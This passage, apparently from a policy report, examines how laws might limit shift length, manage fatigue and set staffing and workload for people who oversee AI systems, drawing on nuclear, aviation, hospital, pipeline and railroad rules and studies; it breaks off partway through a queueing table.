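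A law that relied only on the 54-hour average would permit the roster, including its seventh night, because the deployer could schedule 84 hours in one week and 48 in each of the next five, which averages exactly 54 a week. The sequestration exception might also permit the roster, because 84 hours is within the 86 that the NRC allowed in 2020.

Under EU law, the employer may also be able to schedule seven nights in a row. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that the weekly rest can fall anywhere within each seven-day period. A worker could therefore rest near the start of one period and near the end of the next, with more than six working days in between. The eight-hour limit on hazardous or straining night work would still prohibit this roster where that limit applies.

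The aviation rules limit long runs of night shifts more strictly than Part 26 does. A pilot may work a 12-hour duty that starts at 7 pm if it includes no more than two flights, but six in a row would exceed both the 60-hour weekly limit and the limit on consecutive nights. Regulations normally cap an air traffic controller's shift at ten hours, so she could not work even one. A legislator who copied the nuclear rule because reactors seem the most dangerous workplace would get the weakest of the three protections against a long run of nights.

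### Whether limits help

The largest experiments on limits to working hours come from American hospitals. In the FIRST trial, Bilimoria and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 117 surgical training programmes to standard or flexible rules. The flexible programmes dropped the limits on shift length and the minimum rest between shifts, but kept the cap of 80 hours a week on average. About 9% of patients in each group died or had a serious complication within 30 days.

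The iCOMPARE trial tested a similar change in 63 internal medicine programmes. Silber and colleagues (2019) concluded that flexible rules did not worsen patients' 30-day mortality by more than one percentage point, the margin they had set in advance. Basner and colleagues (2019) tracked the sleep of 398 interns in the trial. Interns under flexible rules slept almost as much as those under standard rules, averaging 6.85 hours a day compared with 7.03, because they caught up after long shifts. But the researchers could not rule out a meaningful loss of alertness under flexible rules.

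These results cast serious doubt on the assumption that a shorter maximum shift must save lives. They don't show that hospitals could safely abandon limits, because every programme kept the weekly one. One percentage point is also a wide margin for deaths. And nurses, pharmacists and senior doctors may catch a trainee's mistake, while a lone overseer of an automated system may have nobody to catch theirs.

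Studies that counted errors give a more useful explanation. Landrigan and colleagues (2004) found that interns in intensive care made 36% more serious errors on a traditional schedule, which included shifts of 24 hours or more, than on one without such shifts. A 2020 trial by Landrigan and colleagues in six children's intensive care units seemed to contradict this. Doctors in training made about 50% more serious errors on the schedule with shorter shifts.

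But those doctors also had more patients each, nearly nine on average compared with fewer than seven. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of patients, the difference disappeared. An AI deployer could easily repeat this mistake by cutting shifts from twelve hours to eight without hiring anyone. Each reviewer might then have to clear more files per hour, and the extra rest could do no good.

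Fixed limits are also not enough on their own to control fatigue at night, according to a 2019 evaluation of European pilot duty limits. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned the evaluation after new limits took effect in 2016. Those limits already reduce the maximum duty for pilots on one or two flights from 13 hours in the morning to 11 at night. The evaluation still found that crews were more likely to be very tired towards the end of night duties, including some of ten hours or less. Much of this evidence came from crews' own ratings, which may understate their fatigue.

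The evidence for the 20-minute screening limit is mixed. Meuter and Lacherez (2016) analysed four months of records from working screeners, whose machines sometimes inserted a fake weapon or bomb into the image of a real bag. Screeners detected fewer of these threats in longer sessions when many bags came through, and the decline began within the first ten minutes. When the pace was slower, time at the screen made less difference.

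Buser and colleagues found less cause for concern. In a simulation published in 2020, professional screeners' detection stayed stable for an hour. The group's four-month field study, published in 2023, also found little sign that detection fell during longer sessions. The screeners in these studies may have worked at a more comfortable pace than those at a busy checkpoint. They were also trained to expect threats, whereas a person reviewing an AI system's work who has seen nothing wrong for weeks may not expect problems.

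Together, these studies make a universal 20-minute limit on attention hard to defend. Legislators could reasonably require breaks for people who review AI outputs continuously, since factory injuries also rose between breaks. But the interval should depend on the pace of the work, and a deployer should be allowed to extend it if tests with planted errors show that its reviewers can safely work longer.

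### What the numbers can and cannot control

A limit on hours controls when people work but can't ensure that they sleep afterwards. An overseer on night shifts can follow every rule, sleep badly during the day and still arrive tired.

She may also have a second job. Part 26 counts only the hours a person works for the licensee, the company that runs the plant. This omission matters more in AI oversight, where a freelance reviewer might check one company's outputs all day and another's all evening. A law could require deployers to ask about other work and count it towards the weekly maximum, although deployers would have to rely on reviewers to answer honestly.

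Fixed limits also don't account for differences between people, and employers may treat the maximum as a normal shift. For these reasons, Part 117 lets an airline depart from some limits if it can show through an approved fatigue risk management system that its alternative is at least as safe.

Even so, fixed limits are easier to enforce than the AI Act's requirement of "necessary support". An inspector can check a roster against a 72-hour limit in a few minutes, without deciding whether anyone was tired or whether tiredness caused a particular error. An overseer can use the same limit to refuse a seventh night shift without having to prove, or even notice, that she is unfit to work.

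Legislators can also make a fixed limit hard to bargain away by putting it where the parties can't change it by agreement. The controllers lost their twelve-hour rest before midnight shifts because it was in an agency order and a union contract, which the agency and the union could change between themselves. The ten-hour daily cap is in federal regulations, so to change it the agency would have to propose an amendment publicly and consider objections. The union had good reasons for its choice, but nobody in those talks represented the passengers. People affected by an AI system would also be unrepresented if deployers and overseers could waive a limit by contract.

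For overseers who monitor live systems at night, the pilots' rules are a better starting point than Part 26 because they limit the length of a night duty and the number of consecutive nights. A legislator might begin with a maximum of ten hours for a night shift, 60 hours in any seven days, and three or four nights in a row. The accident figures from Folkard, Tucker and colleagues support caution about the twelfth hour of a shift and the fourth night in a row, though no study of AI overseers has tested these exact limits. Aurora would have to shorten its remote assistants' night shifts to comply.

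## Requiring organisations to manage fatigue risk

A ten-hour limit on night shifts does not prevent fatigue in an overseer who lay awake all day before her shift. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, describes fixed duty limits as a single defence under which any schedule inside the limits counts as safe and any schedule outside them counts as unsafe. A law can instead make the organisation responsible for managing fatigue. Aviation has the most developed version of this approach, the fatigue risk management system (FRMS).

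### What the organisation has to do

Aviation regulators' main guidance on these systems is ICAO's *Manual for the Oversight of Fatigue Management Approaches* (2016). Airlines have a companion guide, first published in 2011. According to IFALPA's *Fatigue Risk Management Systems*, a position paper from the international pilots' federation, the federation wrote it jointly with ICAO and the airlines' association IATA, so the method has support from both employers and staff. A deployer whose team monitors an AI system overnight could follow the same steps:

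1. Policy. A senior executive signs a statement of which jobs the system covers, who is responsible for fatigue and what resources they have. ICAO treats responsibility as shared, because managers write the rosters but staff decide how to use their time off.
2. Finding hazards. The deployer looks for risky patterns in next month's roster, such as a sixth night in a row. It also collects fatigue reports from staff, compares planned hours with the hours people really worked, and checks whether past errors happened late in the night.
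3. Measurement. Airlines ask crew members to keep sleep diaries, wear wrist monitors that record movement, and take short reaction tests on duty.
4. Controls. The deployer changes the roster, adds a second person for the early morning, allows naps or moves difficult reviews to an earlier hour.
5. Monitoring. It tracks a few indicators, such as how often shifts overrun, and acts when they get worse.
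6. Audit. Somebody outside the team checks whether the deployer does what its documents describe, and whether people are any less tired.

An AI deployer has an advantage in measuring fatigue because its software already records much of what overseers do. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, and whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise. If an overseer misses a planted error, the deployer could give her a break or move her to another task. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could later use the data to judge performance. An overseer who expects that has good reason to slow down artificially or hide her tiredness.

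Section 117.7 of the US federal rules lets an airline use a fatigue risk management system (FRMS) to exceed the pilots' limits only after the FAA has approved the system as protecting against fatigue-related accidents and incidents at least as well as those limits do. The system must include a fatigue policy, training, fatigue reporting, monitoring of crew fatigue, incident reporting and a performance evaluation.

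Since accidents are too rare to compare, an airline has to rely on measures such as crews' sleep and alertness. Wu and colleagues (2018) recommend equivalence testing, in which the airline decides in advance how large a difference would matter and then has to show that the real difference is smaller. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small study can easily miss a large difference.

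An AI deployer would need a lot of data to pass such a test. Suppose the law allows ten-hour night shifts and the deployer wants twelve. Its overseers miss 20% of planted errors on the ten-hour shifts, and the regulator will accept a miss rate below 25% on the longer shifts. Even if the true miss rate is the same on both schedules, the deployer would need about 790 planted errors on each for an 80% chance of passing (with a one-sided test at the 5% level). A large robotaxi company could perhaps manage this in simulations, but a water company with five overseers could not.

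### Checking whether people have slept

*Managing Fatigue: It's About Sleep* (2005), by Drew Dawson and Kirsty McCulloch, describes a fatigue management model with five layers at which an organisation can stop a bad roster from ending in an accident. The checks in the table are examples for AI oversight.

| Layer | Question | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep opportunity | Does the roster leave enough time to sleep? | Fixed limits or a fatigue model |
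| Sleep obtained | Did the overseer sleep? | Her own account, a diary or a wrist monitor |
| Symptoms | Does she seem tired? | A checklist or a colleague's observation |
| Errors | Is she missing things? | Planted errors or a second reviewer |
| Incidents | Did fatigue contribute to any harm? | An investigation that covers her roster and sleep |

Limits on working hours apply only to the top layer. For the next layer, Dawson and McCulloch propose a simple rule. A worker should have slept at least five hours in the 24 hours before the shift and at least 12 in the 48 hours before it. By the end of the shift, she should not have been awake for longer than she slept in those 48 hours.

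An overseer might sleep six hours one night and five the next, then finish her shift after 16 hours awake.

| Test | Required | Her figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep in the last 24 hours | At least 5 hours | 5 | Passes, with nothing to spare |
| Sleep in the last 48 hours | At least 12 hours | 11 | Fails by 1 hour |
| Time awake at the end of the shift | No more than 11 hours | 16 | Fails by 5 hours |

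If she works from 7 pm to 7 am, she woke at 3 pm and will have been awake for 11 hours by 2 am, with five hours of the shift left. She would have needed 16 hours of sleep over the two days to work until 7 am within the rule.

When a worker fails the test, an employer can bar them from working or take extra precautions. A scored version of the rule adds four points for each hour of sleep below the minimum for the last 24 hours, two for each hour below the minimum for the last 48, and one for each excess hour awake. She would score seven (0 + 2 + 5), and her employer might bring in a colleague to take over at 2 am.

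The rule costs little, and an overseer can apply it herself. It is also easier for her to report how long she slept than to judge whether she is fit to work, which sleep-deprived people do badly. But she may not know exactly how long she slept, and if she loses a night's pay for failing the test, she has a reason to overstate it.

The rule also misses some tired people. Someone who sleeps six hours every night always passes both sleep tests, although Van Dongen's volunteers performed steadily worse on six hours in bed. The rule takes no account of the body clock, so 11 hours awake counts the same at 2 am as at 6 pm.

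### What a fatigue model can predict

Biomathematical fatigue models include the body clock. They estimate how alert an average person would be at each point in a schedule, from the time since waking, earlier sleep and the time of day. Torbjörn Åkerstedt and Simon Folkard developed a well-known example, the three-process model. Without its smaller adjustments, it works like this:

alertness = S + C

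S = 2.4 + (S₀ − 2.4) × e^(−0.0353 × hours awake)

C = 2.5 × cos(2π × (time of day − 16.8) / 24)

S is the effect of sleep and waking. When a person wakes, S starts at S₀, which is about 14 after a full sleep, and it declines through the day. C is the effect of the body clock, which peaks just before 5 pm and is lowest just before 5 am. On the resulting scale, 14 means high alertness, people begin to struggle to stay awake at about 7, and 3 means extreme sleepiness.

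After 16 hours awake, S has fallen from 14 to about 9.0. If the shift ends at 11 pm, the body clock subtracts only 0.1, and the model predicts an alertness of 8.9. If it ends at 7 am, the body clock subtracts 2.1, which leaves 6.9. The overseer who has slept badly would finish at 7 am with an alertness of 5.8 if her short sleeps left S at 12 instead of 14 when she woke.

Fatigue models are useful for comparing rosters before anyone works them. The US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA, 2011) requires passenger railroads to use a fatigue model in analysing their train crews' schedules, and to submit the schedules for its approval, along with plans to reduce the risk of fatigue.

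But a fatigue model cannot show that a particular overseer is fit for work. Its predictions are for an average person, and people differ widely in how they respond to sleep loss. Many employers enter only the roster, so the software has to estimate when staff slept. That estimate won't account for a baby who kept the overseer awake or for her untreated sleep disorder. The models also generally predict sleepiness or reaction times, and nobody has established what score corresponds to an unacceptable number of missed AI errors.

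An employer can misuse this uncertainty by choosing a threshold that its roster already passes. A regulator should therefore ask why the employer chose that threshold and whether staff reports of fatigue agree with the model's predictions. If the model predicts low risk at 5 am but half the team report nodding off, the employer should trust the reports over the model.

### How American pipeline companies manage controllers' fatigue

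Pipeline controllers do work much like AI oversight. They use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software to watch pressures, flows and valve positions on screens, and they step in when something looks wrong. The US pipeline regulator is the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA). Its advisory to companies, *Pipeline Safety* (2005), noted that many controllers worked 10- and 12-hour shifts at sedentary tasks that needed high vigilance, with less chance of taking breaks.

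PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2009), the final rule on control rooms, traces its origins to several accidents, investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board, in which the screens showed signs of a leak but controllers were slow to respond. After studying these control-room systems, the board called for better displays, alarm reviews, simulator training and data collection on controller fatigue. In 2006, Congress passed a law requiring every pipeline company to have a human factors plan for its control rooms, including a limit on controllers' hours.

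The regulator left each company to choose its own maximum. It argued that this would allow for differences between pipelines, and it expected companies to have a scientific basis for their figures. Some members of the public wanted one limit for the whole industry. The Safety Board also objected that the proposal did not require companies to consider fatigue research and the body clock when setting shifts. PHMSA responded by requiring enough time off for eight hours of continuous sleep, but considered a general reference to research unnecessary. After the gas industry objected, it also dropped a proposal for extra fatigue measures where a controller works alone. That would be a poor choice for AI overseers, because someone working alone at night has no colleague to notice that she is falling asleep.

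eCFR's *Control room management* gives the current rule for pipelines that carry oil and other hazardous liquids, section 195.446. Section 192.631 imposes the same fatigue duties on gas pipelines. A company must:

- set shift lengths and rotations that leave controllers enough time off for eight hours of continuous sleep;
- teach controllers and supervisors how to reduce fatigue, including how off-duty activities contribute to it, and how to recognise its effects;
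- set a maximum on controllers' hours, which it may exceed in an emergency if the pipeline's safety requires it;
- keep a written plan for managing alarms, check every month for false or disabled safety alarms, and review the plan every year;
- review every year how much work each controller has, so that controllers have time to analyse and respond to alarms;
- check after each reportable accident whether controller fatigue contributed, and correct any problem it finds;
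- keep records that show compliance and justify any departure from its procedures.

The alarm and workload duties address problems that more sleep would not solve. In July 2010, before companies had to apply the rule, an Enbridge oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan. The controllers misread the alarms, restarted the pipeline twice and took 17 hours to recognise the rupture. The Safety Board focused its explanation on training and poor procedures.

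Small gas companies are exempt from most of the rule, but not from the fatigue duties. According to PHMSA's *Control Room Management Frequently Asked Questions* (2018), controllers remain covered even if the software detects abnormal conditions and makes the pipeline safe by itself. American pipeline companies therefore cannot use the robotaxi companies' main argument against rest rules.

For controllers who work nights or irregular hours, the same guidance recommends no more than 14 duty hours in any 24 and 65 in any seven days, with at least 35 hours off after five 12-hour shifts. Duty time includes handovers, meetings and training. The guidance also advises companies to take extra precautions after the first eight hours of a shift, between 2 am and 6 am, and after three nights in a row. These might include naps, task rotation or a second check of completed work.

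The six-night roster from earlier would comply with the binding requirement for sleep, because the overseer has 12 hours off between shifts. However, its 72 hours a week, even before handovers, would exceed the guidance. The guidance figures are not legally binding, but a company that follows them can probably show compliance. A company that exceeds them must show that it has not raised the risk of fatigue, or that its precautions offset the added risk. PHMSA also warns that its inspectors will ask more questions about the fourth to seventh consecutive night. An AI law could likewise set a default figure that a deployer may exceed only if it can explain why.

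It is hard to tell how well the rule has worked. PHMSA's *Cited Regulation Information* has a page for enforcement cases under the gas rule's maximum-hours clause, but citations mainly show whether companies set a limit and kept to it. A prominent penalty proposed under the control-room rules had little to do with fatigue. Luczak reports in *PHMSA Issues $1MM Proposed Civil Penalty to Colonial Pipeline* that the agency proposed a penalty of $986,400 for several probable violations, and said that poor planning for a manual restart had worsened the disruption after a 2021 cyberattack.

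The paperwork seems manageable for an industry of this size. PHMSA estimated in *Control Room Management / Human Factors* that companies would spend about 127,000 hours a year on the rule's record-keeping, roughly the work of 64 full-time employees across all pipelines. That excludes the greater expense of hiring controllers to fill a less tiring roster.

### How EU air traffic providers set their own limits

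EU air traffic rules also leave the numbers to the employer, but they are more specific about which numbers it must set. Under Regulation 2017/373, which has applied since January 2020, each air traffic control provider must specify:

- the maximum number of consecutive working days and hours per duty period;
- the longest time a controller may work without a break, and the ratio of duty to breaks;
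- the minimum rest between duties, and the minimum number of rest periods in a roster cycle;
- the maximum number of consecutive duties that run into the night, and the minimum rest after one.

This list would suit AI oversight well because it covers time at the screen as well as time at work. A deployer required to fill in every item would have to address breaks, which Part 26 overlooks for nuclear workers. But it could still choose poor limits. The list does not stop an aviation provider from choosing 12 hours per duty period, although general working-time law still applies and the national aviation authority can challenge a roster that fails to manage fatigue.

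The provider must also consult its controllers or their representatives while it develops and applies the roster. Controllers know which shifts leave them exhausted and which breaks they never manage to take. Consultation gives them no veto, though, and their interests may differ from those of passengers. Shift workers often like compressed schedules with short rests because they get more days off in a row. An AI deployer should consult its overseers for the same reason, but a regulator should not accept a dangerous roster just because the staff agreed to it.

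### Does fatigue risk management work?

*How Effective Are Fatigue Risk Management Systems (FRMS)?* (Sprajcer et al., 2022) reviewed 231 publications and found few studies that tested a whole system. The evidence was better for the parts of a system, as fatigue models, self-reports and performance monitoring had each improved some measures of safety or fatigue. The review inferred from this that complete systems probably improve safety too.

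That inference is reasonable but fairly weak. A company might adopt every component but ignore what it learns, and researchers are more likely to study companies that take fatigue seriously. Dawson, who helped develop the method, was also one of the reviewers, so the review was not independent. The reviewers point out that these systems depend on committed managers, a good safety culture and enough resources.

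Newer evidence comes mostly from surveys. In 2023 the consultancy Baines Simmons surveyed nearly 6,900 European pilots for the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots. About three quarters said they had briefly fallen asleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. European airlines must both keep to fixed limits on working hours and manage fatigue, so combining the two approaches does not guarantee that pilots stay alert. But tired pilots may have been more likely to answer, and the survey cannot show how tired pilots would have been under either approach alone.

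American railroads provide similar evidence about fixed limits. *FRA Lacks Written Procedures and Formal Planning for Oversight* (2024), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, cites a survey of more than 9,000 train engineers and conductors. Just under 40% were highly fatigued, even though federal law limits their hours, and those workers were twice as likely to report a fatigue-related safety event. Yet the limits did seem to help somewhat. After Congress tightened them in 2008, the time that staff at the largest railroads spent working at a high risk of fatigue fell by about 29%. Government auditors calculated this with a fatigue model, so the figure describes better schedules and may not reflect how people slept.

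### Comparing the two approaches

| | Fixed limits | Fatigue risk management |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evidence | Mixed results from trials; better evidence against very long shifts | Some evidence for the parts, little for whole systems |
| Flexibility | One number for everyone, apart from listed exceptions | Fits the job, the workload and the people |
| Cost to small organisations | Extra staff, but little analysis | Analysis and expert help, plus any extra staff |
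| Demands on the regulator | Inspectors check rosters and time records | Specialists judge data, models and precautions |
| Scope for paper compliance | False time records, or more work packed into legal hours | A convincing plan that changes nothing |

The safety evidence doesn't settle the choice between the approaches. No study has compared them among AI overseers, and most organisations in other industries use some of each. The choice therefore depends more on practical differences.

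A small deployer would struggle to run a full fatigue risk management system (FRMS). With only four overseers, colleagues can easily guess who filed a confidential fatigue report, and one person's bad month can look like a trend. In aviation, according to IATA's *FRMS White Paper* (2025), "Not every operator can or should implement a full FRMS", though all of them have to manage fatigue in some way.

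The regulator may struggle even more. DOT OIG found that only three people at the railroad regulator oversaw working hours and fatigue management for the entire US industry, which employs tens of thousands of train crew. The agency was supposed to audit passenger railroads' schedules and fatigue plans every two years. It approved schedules that the railroads submitted in 2012 but never did the audits, so it could not know whether the railroads were reducing fatigue. FRA's *Fatigue Risk Management Programs for Certain Passenger and Freight Railroads* (2022) then gave the agency more plans to review. AI regulators are newer to fatigue than the railroad agency and would have to oversee far more varied jobs.

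With so little supervision, a company can easily comply on paper by appointing a committee, buying a fatigue model and training everyone in sleep hygiene, while keeping the same roster. An inspector can test for this by asking when the system last changed a shift and what happened after the last ten fatigue reports. If nothing has ever changed, the system is not working, unless the original roster was already excellent.

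Fixed limits are much easier to enforce, but a company can comply with them and still exhaust its staff. A limit that allows a ten-hour night shift allows it whether the overseer handles twenty alarms or two hundred. A duty to manage fatigue at least requires the employer to consider that difference in workload.

### A combined rule with an outer limit

A legislator can combine both approaches by setting a legal limit and requiring each deployer to have a plan for managing fatigue within it. The limit would prevent the worst rosters even if the plan were useless, while the plan would deal with risks the limit cannot address, such as poor daytime sleep or an unusually busy night.

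The railroad audit is a good argument for this combination. Passenger railroads have fixed limits as well as fatigue plans, so when the agency stopped auditing the plans, the limits still applied. If the law had relied on plans alone, little would have been left to enforce. In aviation too, IATA notes that every country must have fixed limits, whether or not it allows airlines to use an FRMS.

Opponents can reply that a combined rule makes deployers pay for both extra staff to meet the limit and a system to manage the remaining fatigue. Deployers may also come to treat the outer limit as the normal shift length.

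A low maximum shift length can even make a roster worse. Suppose four people share a control desk that is staffed around the clock, so each works an average of 42 hours a week. With 12-hour shifts, each person works three or four times a week. If the law caps night shifts at ten hours, the deployer might switch to eight-hour shifts, and each person would then work five or six times a week. Their shifts would be shorter, but they could work more nights in a row, and the risk of accidents also rises over consecutive nights. The deployer could avoid this with three overlapping ten-hour shifts, but each day would then require 30 hours of staff time instead of 24.

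This is a serious objection to a rigid ten-hour cap, and the pipeline guidance suggests an answer. Legislators could make ten hours the default for night shifts that involve live monitoring, and allow up to 12 if the deployer limits consecutive nights, provides relief in the early morning and tests whether overseers still catch planted errors. No deployer could go beyond 12 hours, however good its data. This is stricter than the US pilot rules, which let an airline exceed the limits once the FAA approves its system. The difference seems justified for now, because airlines can draw on decades of research on crew fatigue and AI deployers have almost none.

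Small deployers should have a simpler option. Australia's aviation regulator offers operators three levels: basic limits with few other duties, looser limits for those that also manage fatigue hazards, and a full fatigue risk management system (FRMS) for those that want more freedom. Sprajcer and colleagues recommend a similar choice between tight hours and a risk-based system. A water company with five overseers could limit them to 10-hour night shifts, no more than three in a row, and do little more than train its staff and act on their reports. A robotaxi company that wanted 12-hour night shifts would have to collect evidence to support them.

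People who review files during the day need no such limit, but their employers should still have to check whether reviewers get their breaks and whether they miss more errors as the queue grows. A benefits agency might find that its reviewers catch most planted errors in the morning and far fewer after their sixtieth case. It would then need to give each reviewer fewer cases or hire more people, because starting the shift at a different time would not shorten the queue.

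## Setting the number of people and the workload

Capping overseers' shifts does little good if each overseer then has more work per hour. The best evidence of this is the hospital trial in which doctors made more serious errors on a schedule with shorter shifts, though its results are harder to interpret than they first appear.

### Better-rested doctors with more patients

*Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) compared a schedule that included shifts of 24 hours or more with one that limited shifts to 16 hours, in six American children's intensive care units between 2013 and 2017. Every unit used both schedules in random order, for eight months each after a four-month settling-in period. Observers followed the resident doctors around the clock for 72,102 hours. Two physicians who did not know which schedule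 was in use then classified each suspected error.

Each week, the doctors on shorter shifts worked 62 hours instead of 68 and slept almost four hours more. But they also had about two more patients each, and they made 97.1 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days instead of 79.0, an increase of 53% after adjustment for the hospital and the period.

In the trial of shorter shifts, errors rose at the three hospital units that already had the most patients per doctor and fell by about three quarters at the unit with the fewest. According to Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers*, doctors began with four or five patients each at one unit and ten at another.

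This pattern suggests that workload cancelled out the benefit of sleep, but the statistical adjustment supports that only weakly. The shorter schedule appeared to cut errors by 46% when the researchers entered patients per doctor as a continuous number, and by 26% when they sorted the same numbers into four bands. With three bands, it appeared to increase errors by 32%. The researchers call these findings exploratory.

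Errors by other staff are another reason for caution. Other staff made about 52 errors per 1,000 patient-days on the longer schedule and 84 on the shorter one, calculated by subtracting the residents' errors from each unit's total. Overloaded residents may have left more work to their colleagues, but something else may also have changed, such as the quality of handovers between shifts.

In the same group's 2004 trial, shorter shifts did reduce errors. The hospital had added a fourth intern to the usual three when it shortened the shifts, so each intern's workload stayed about the same, which makes the workload explanation more plausible. A law that caps overseers' hours should also require the deployer to show that the cap has not raised caseloads.

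### How many people one post needs

A year has 8,760 hours. Suppose each overseer provides 1,700 productive hours, which is a 40-hour week for 52 weeks minus about 48 days of holiday, sick leave and training. Keeping one post filled around the clock all year then takes 8,760 ÷ 1,700, or about 5.2 people. Four people could cover the post only if they averaged 42 hours a week and never took leave.

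Nuclear regulators use a similar figure. Under the traditional review criteria, a plant needs enough licensed staff for at least five shift rotations. The NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) tells reviewers to consider whether newer plants need as many.

Rules on hours and breaks increase the number of people needed. With three overlapping ten-hour shifts a day, one post needs about 6.4 people. Breaks require fewer extra staff per desk in a large control room. If everyone gets ten minutes away from the screen each hour, one relief worker can cover five desks and still take a break. Five desks would need about 31 employees instead of 26. An overseer who works alone can take a break only if a second qualified person is nearby.

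### A fixed minimum

The simplest staffing requirement is a number written into the law. Before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, US regulations required only one operator at the controls and a senior operator on site or on call. In 1983 the NRC adopted a table of minimum crews (eCFR, section 50.54(m)). These are some of its requirements for each shift when every reactor on the site is running.

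| Reactors | Control rooms | Senior operators | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | 2 | 2 |
| Two | One | 2 | 3 |
| Two | Two | 3 | 4 |
| Three | Three | 4 | 6 |

At 5.2 people per post, even the four-person crew for one reactor requires about 21 licensed employees.

The regulation also controls where these people are and what else they do. While a reactor is running, a senior operator must be in the control room and another licensed person must be at the controls. During refuelling, the senior operator who directly supervises the work may have no other duties. An AI law would need similar conditions, or a deployer could count a supervisor who was in another building doing other work.

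An inspector can check a fixed minimum by counting the people on duty. But the NRC guidance warns that the 1983 numbers assume a large conventional reactor and could require too many or too few operators at a plant with a different design. AI systems differ from each other far more than reactors do, so a single table would be wrong for most of them. A fixed minimum is more useful as a narrow safeguard, such as a ban on leaving one person alone overnight with a system that can injure people within minutes.

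### A number backed by tests

NuScale designed a plant in which operators run up to 12 small reactors from one control room, far more than the table covers. NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023) records that the company proposed a crew of six in 2015, which would not have met the table's requirements. NuScale later sought approval for a crew of three, including two senior operators.

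NuScale tested the smaller crew in a simulator. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *NuScale Topical Report* (2021), a letter from the experts who advise the NRC, describes how two crews each went through three demanding scenarios. These included accidents, faults in several reactors at once and the loss of many control-room displays. Observers timed the crews' tasks and measured their workload and awareness of what was happening. Both crews met every criterion, and NRC staff concluded that three operators could run the plant safely.

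The committee agreed, but partly because the reactors are easy to shut down and none of the accidents in the design analysis requires operators to act within 72 hours. It also warned that operators might become overconfident in the computerised interface. It wanted their training to include confusing partial failures as well as complete ones, and recommended an extra engineer while the first plant starts up. A company that wants to use the three-person crew must still apply for an exemption and show that its finished control room has the features NuScale tested.

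AI deployers should adapt the test before using it. Two crews are a small sample, and few deployers could claim that their system needs no human action for 72 hours. The scenarios also concentrated on high workload, whereas an overseer at 4 am may have nothing to do for hours and then get one alarm. A deployer should therefore test its staffing both in the busiest hour it expects and at the end of a quiet night.

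The NRC has since made this approach a regular option. eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* sets out the rule for plants licensed under the newer Part 53. Where safety depends on operators, the applicant proposes how many it needs and supports the number with human-factors analysis. The NRC must approve the plan. Plants that can handle accidents without operator action must still have enough staff to monitor their reactors continually.

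The guidance for these plans includes two ideas that would suit AI oversight. Reviewers look for jobs with conflicting duties, such as a supervisor who must monitor the whole plant while working the controls. One engineer may advise several similar plants if an analysis shows that the workload is manageable. The NRC has accepted a response time of up to ten minutes for that job, so the plan can specify how soon help must arrive as well as how many people provide it.

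Testing a crew is expensive, so a small deployer such as the water company with five overseers would probably prefer a fixed number.

### A ratio

A staffing ratio sets the number of workers according to the amount of work. In 2016 the Australian state of Queensland required selected public hospitals to have at least one nurse for every four patients on day shifts, and one for every seven at night. Physician's Weekly (2021) reports that Matthew McHugh and colleagues studied 231,902 patients before the change and 257,253 two years after it. Mortality fell significantly in the hospitals with the ratio and did not change significantly in the comparison hospitals.

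The study covered 27 hospitals with the ratio and 28 without. India Medtoday's *More nurses lead to fewer patient deaths, readmissions* reports that for each one-patient reduction in a nurse's workload, the chances of death and readmission each fell by 7% and hospital stays became 3% shorter. The state chose which hospitals had to comply, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the improvement. The evidence is still better than for any other staffing requirement discussed here, because the researchers measured what happened to patients after a legal change.

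Ratios may suit nursing better than AI oversight. Slides published by Queensland Health show that the researchers included adults on general medical and surgical wards but excluded women in labour and psychiatric patients. Patients on a general ward differ, but a nurse's four patients usually need similar amounts of care. One AI reviewer's 50 files might be routine address checks and another's disputed disability claims. The looser night ratio is also based on the assumption that patients need less care when they are asleep, whereas a fleet of driverless trucks might need as much help at 3 am as at noon.

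### Publishing the numbers

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to publish every six months how many people moderate their content in each official EU language. They must also publish the moderators' qualifications, training and support, and report how accurate their automated moderation is.

Disclosure costs much less than a staffing minimum and lets outsiders compare companies. In the first reports, in late 2023, X listed about 2,300 moderators and TikTok about 6,100. But these totals don't show how many posts each moderator judged, how long they spent on each one or what hours they worked. A platform could also comply with the disclosure duty while reporting only one Dutch-speaking moderator.

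AI oversight laws should require deployers to publish the workload of their human overseers as well as the headcount. Waymo, for example, has disclosed how many remote assistants it has on duty but, as Axios reported, not how often they intervene, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are idle or overwhelmed.

### Five hundred reviews a day

Reviewing files is the easier workload to calculate. Suppose a benefits agency sends 500 AI-screened claims a day to its reviewers, and tests show that a proper check takes six minutes. The checks take 50 hours in total. In an eight-hour day, each person can spend perhaps six hours on reviews and the rest on breaks, meetings and training. The agency needs 50 ÷ 6 = 8.3 people, so nine must be at work each day.

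Having nine people at work every weekday requires about 11 employees, because people take holidays and fall ill. This assumes each employee works 1,700 hours a year.

If only four reviewers are at work, they have 24 review hours between them, or 2.9 minutes per claim. That is less than half the time a proper check takes. The agency could still report that a human had reviewed every claim, and checking whether it complied with a limit on working hours would not reveal the problem.

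### Forty-three vehicles per assistant

Remote assistants have to answer requests as they arrive, so the average workload is only part of the problem. If a few requests come in at once, vehicles can be left waiting even when assistants are free for much of the hour.

The example below uses Waymo's ratio of about 43 vehicles per assistant and invented request rates, since the real ones are secret. Suppose that requests arrive at random and take an assistant one minute on average, including the time to understand the scene. Utilisation, the share of time an assistant spends on requests, is then:

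utilisation = vehicles per assistant × requests per vehicle per hour × 1/60

If each assistant served only her own 43 vehicles, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait:

average wait = 1 minute × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

The table compares this with a shared pool in which any of 70 assistants can answer any of 3,010 vehicles.

| Requests per vehicle per hour | Utilisation | Average wait, separate groups of 43 | Average wait, shared pool |
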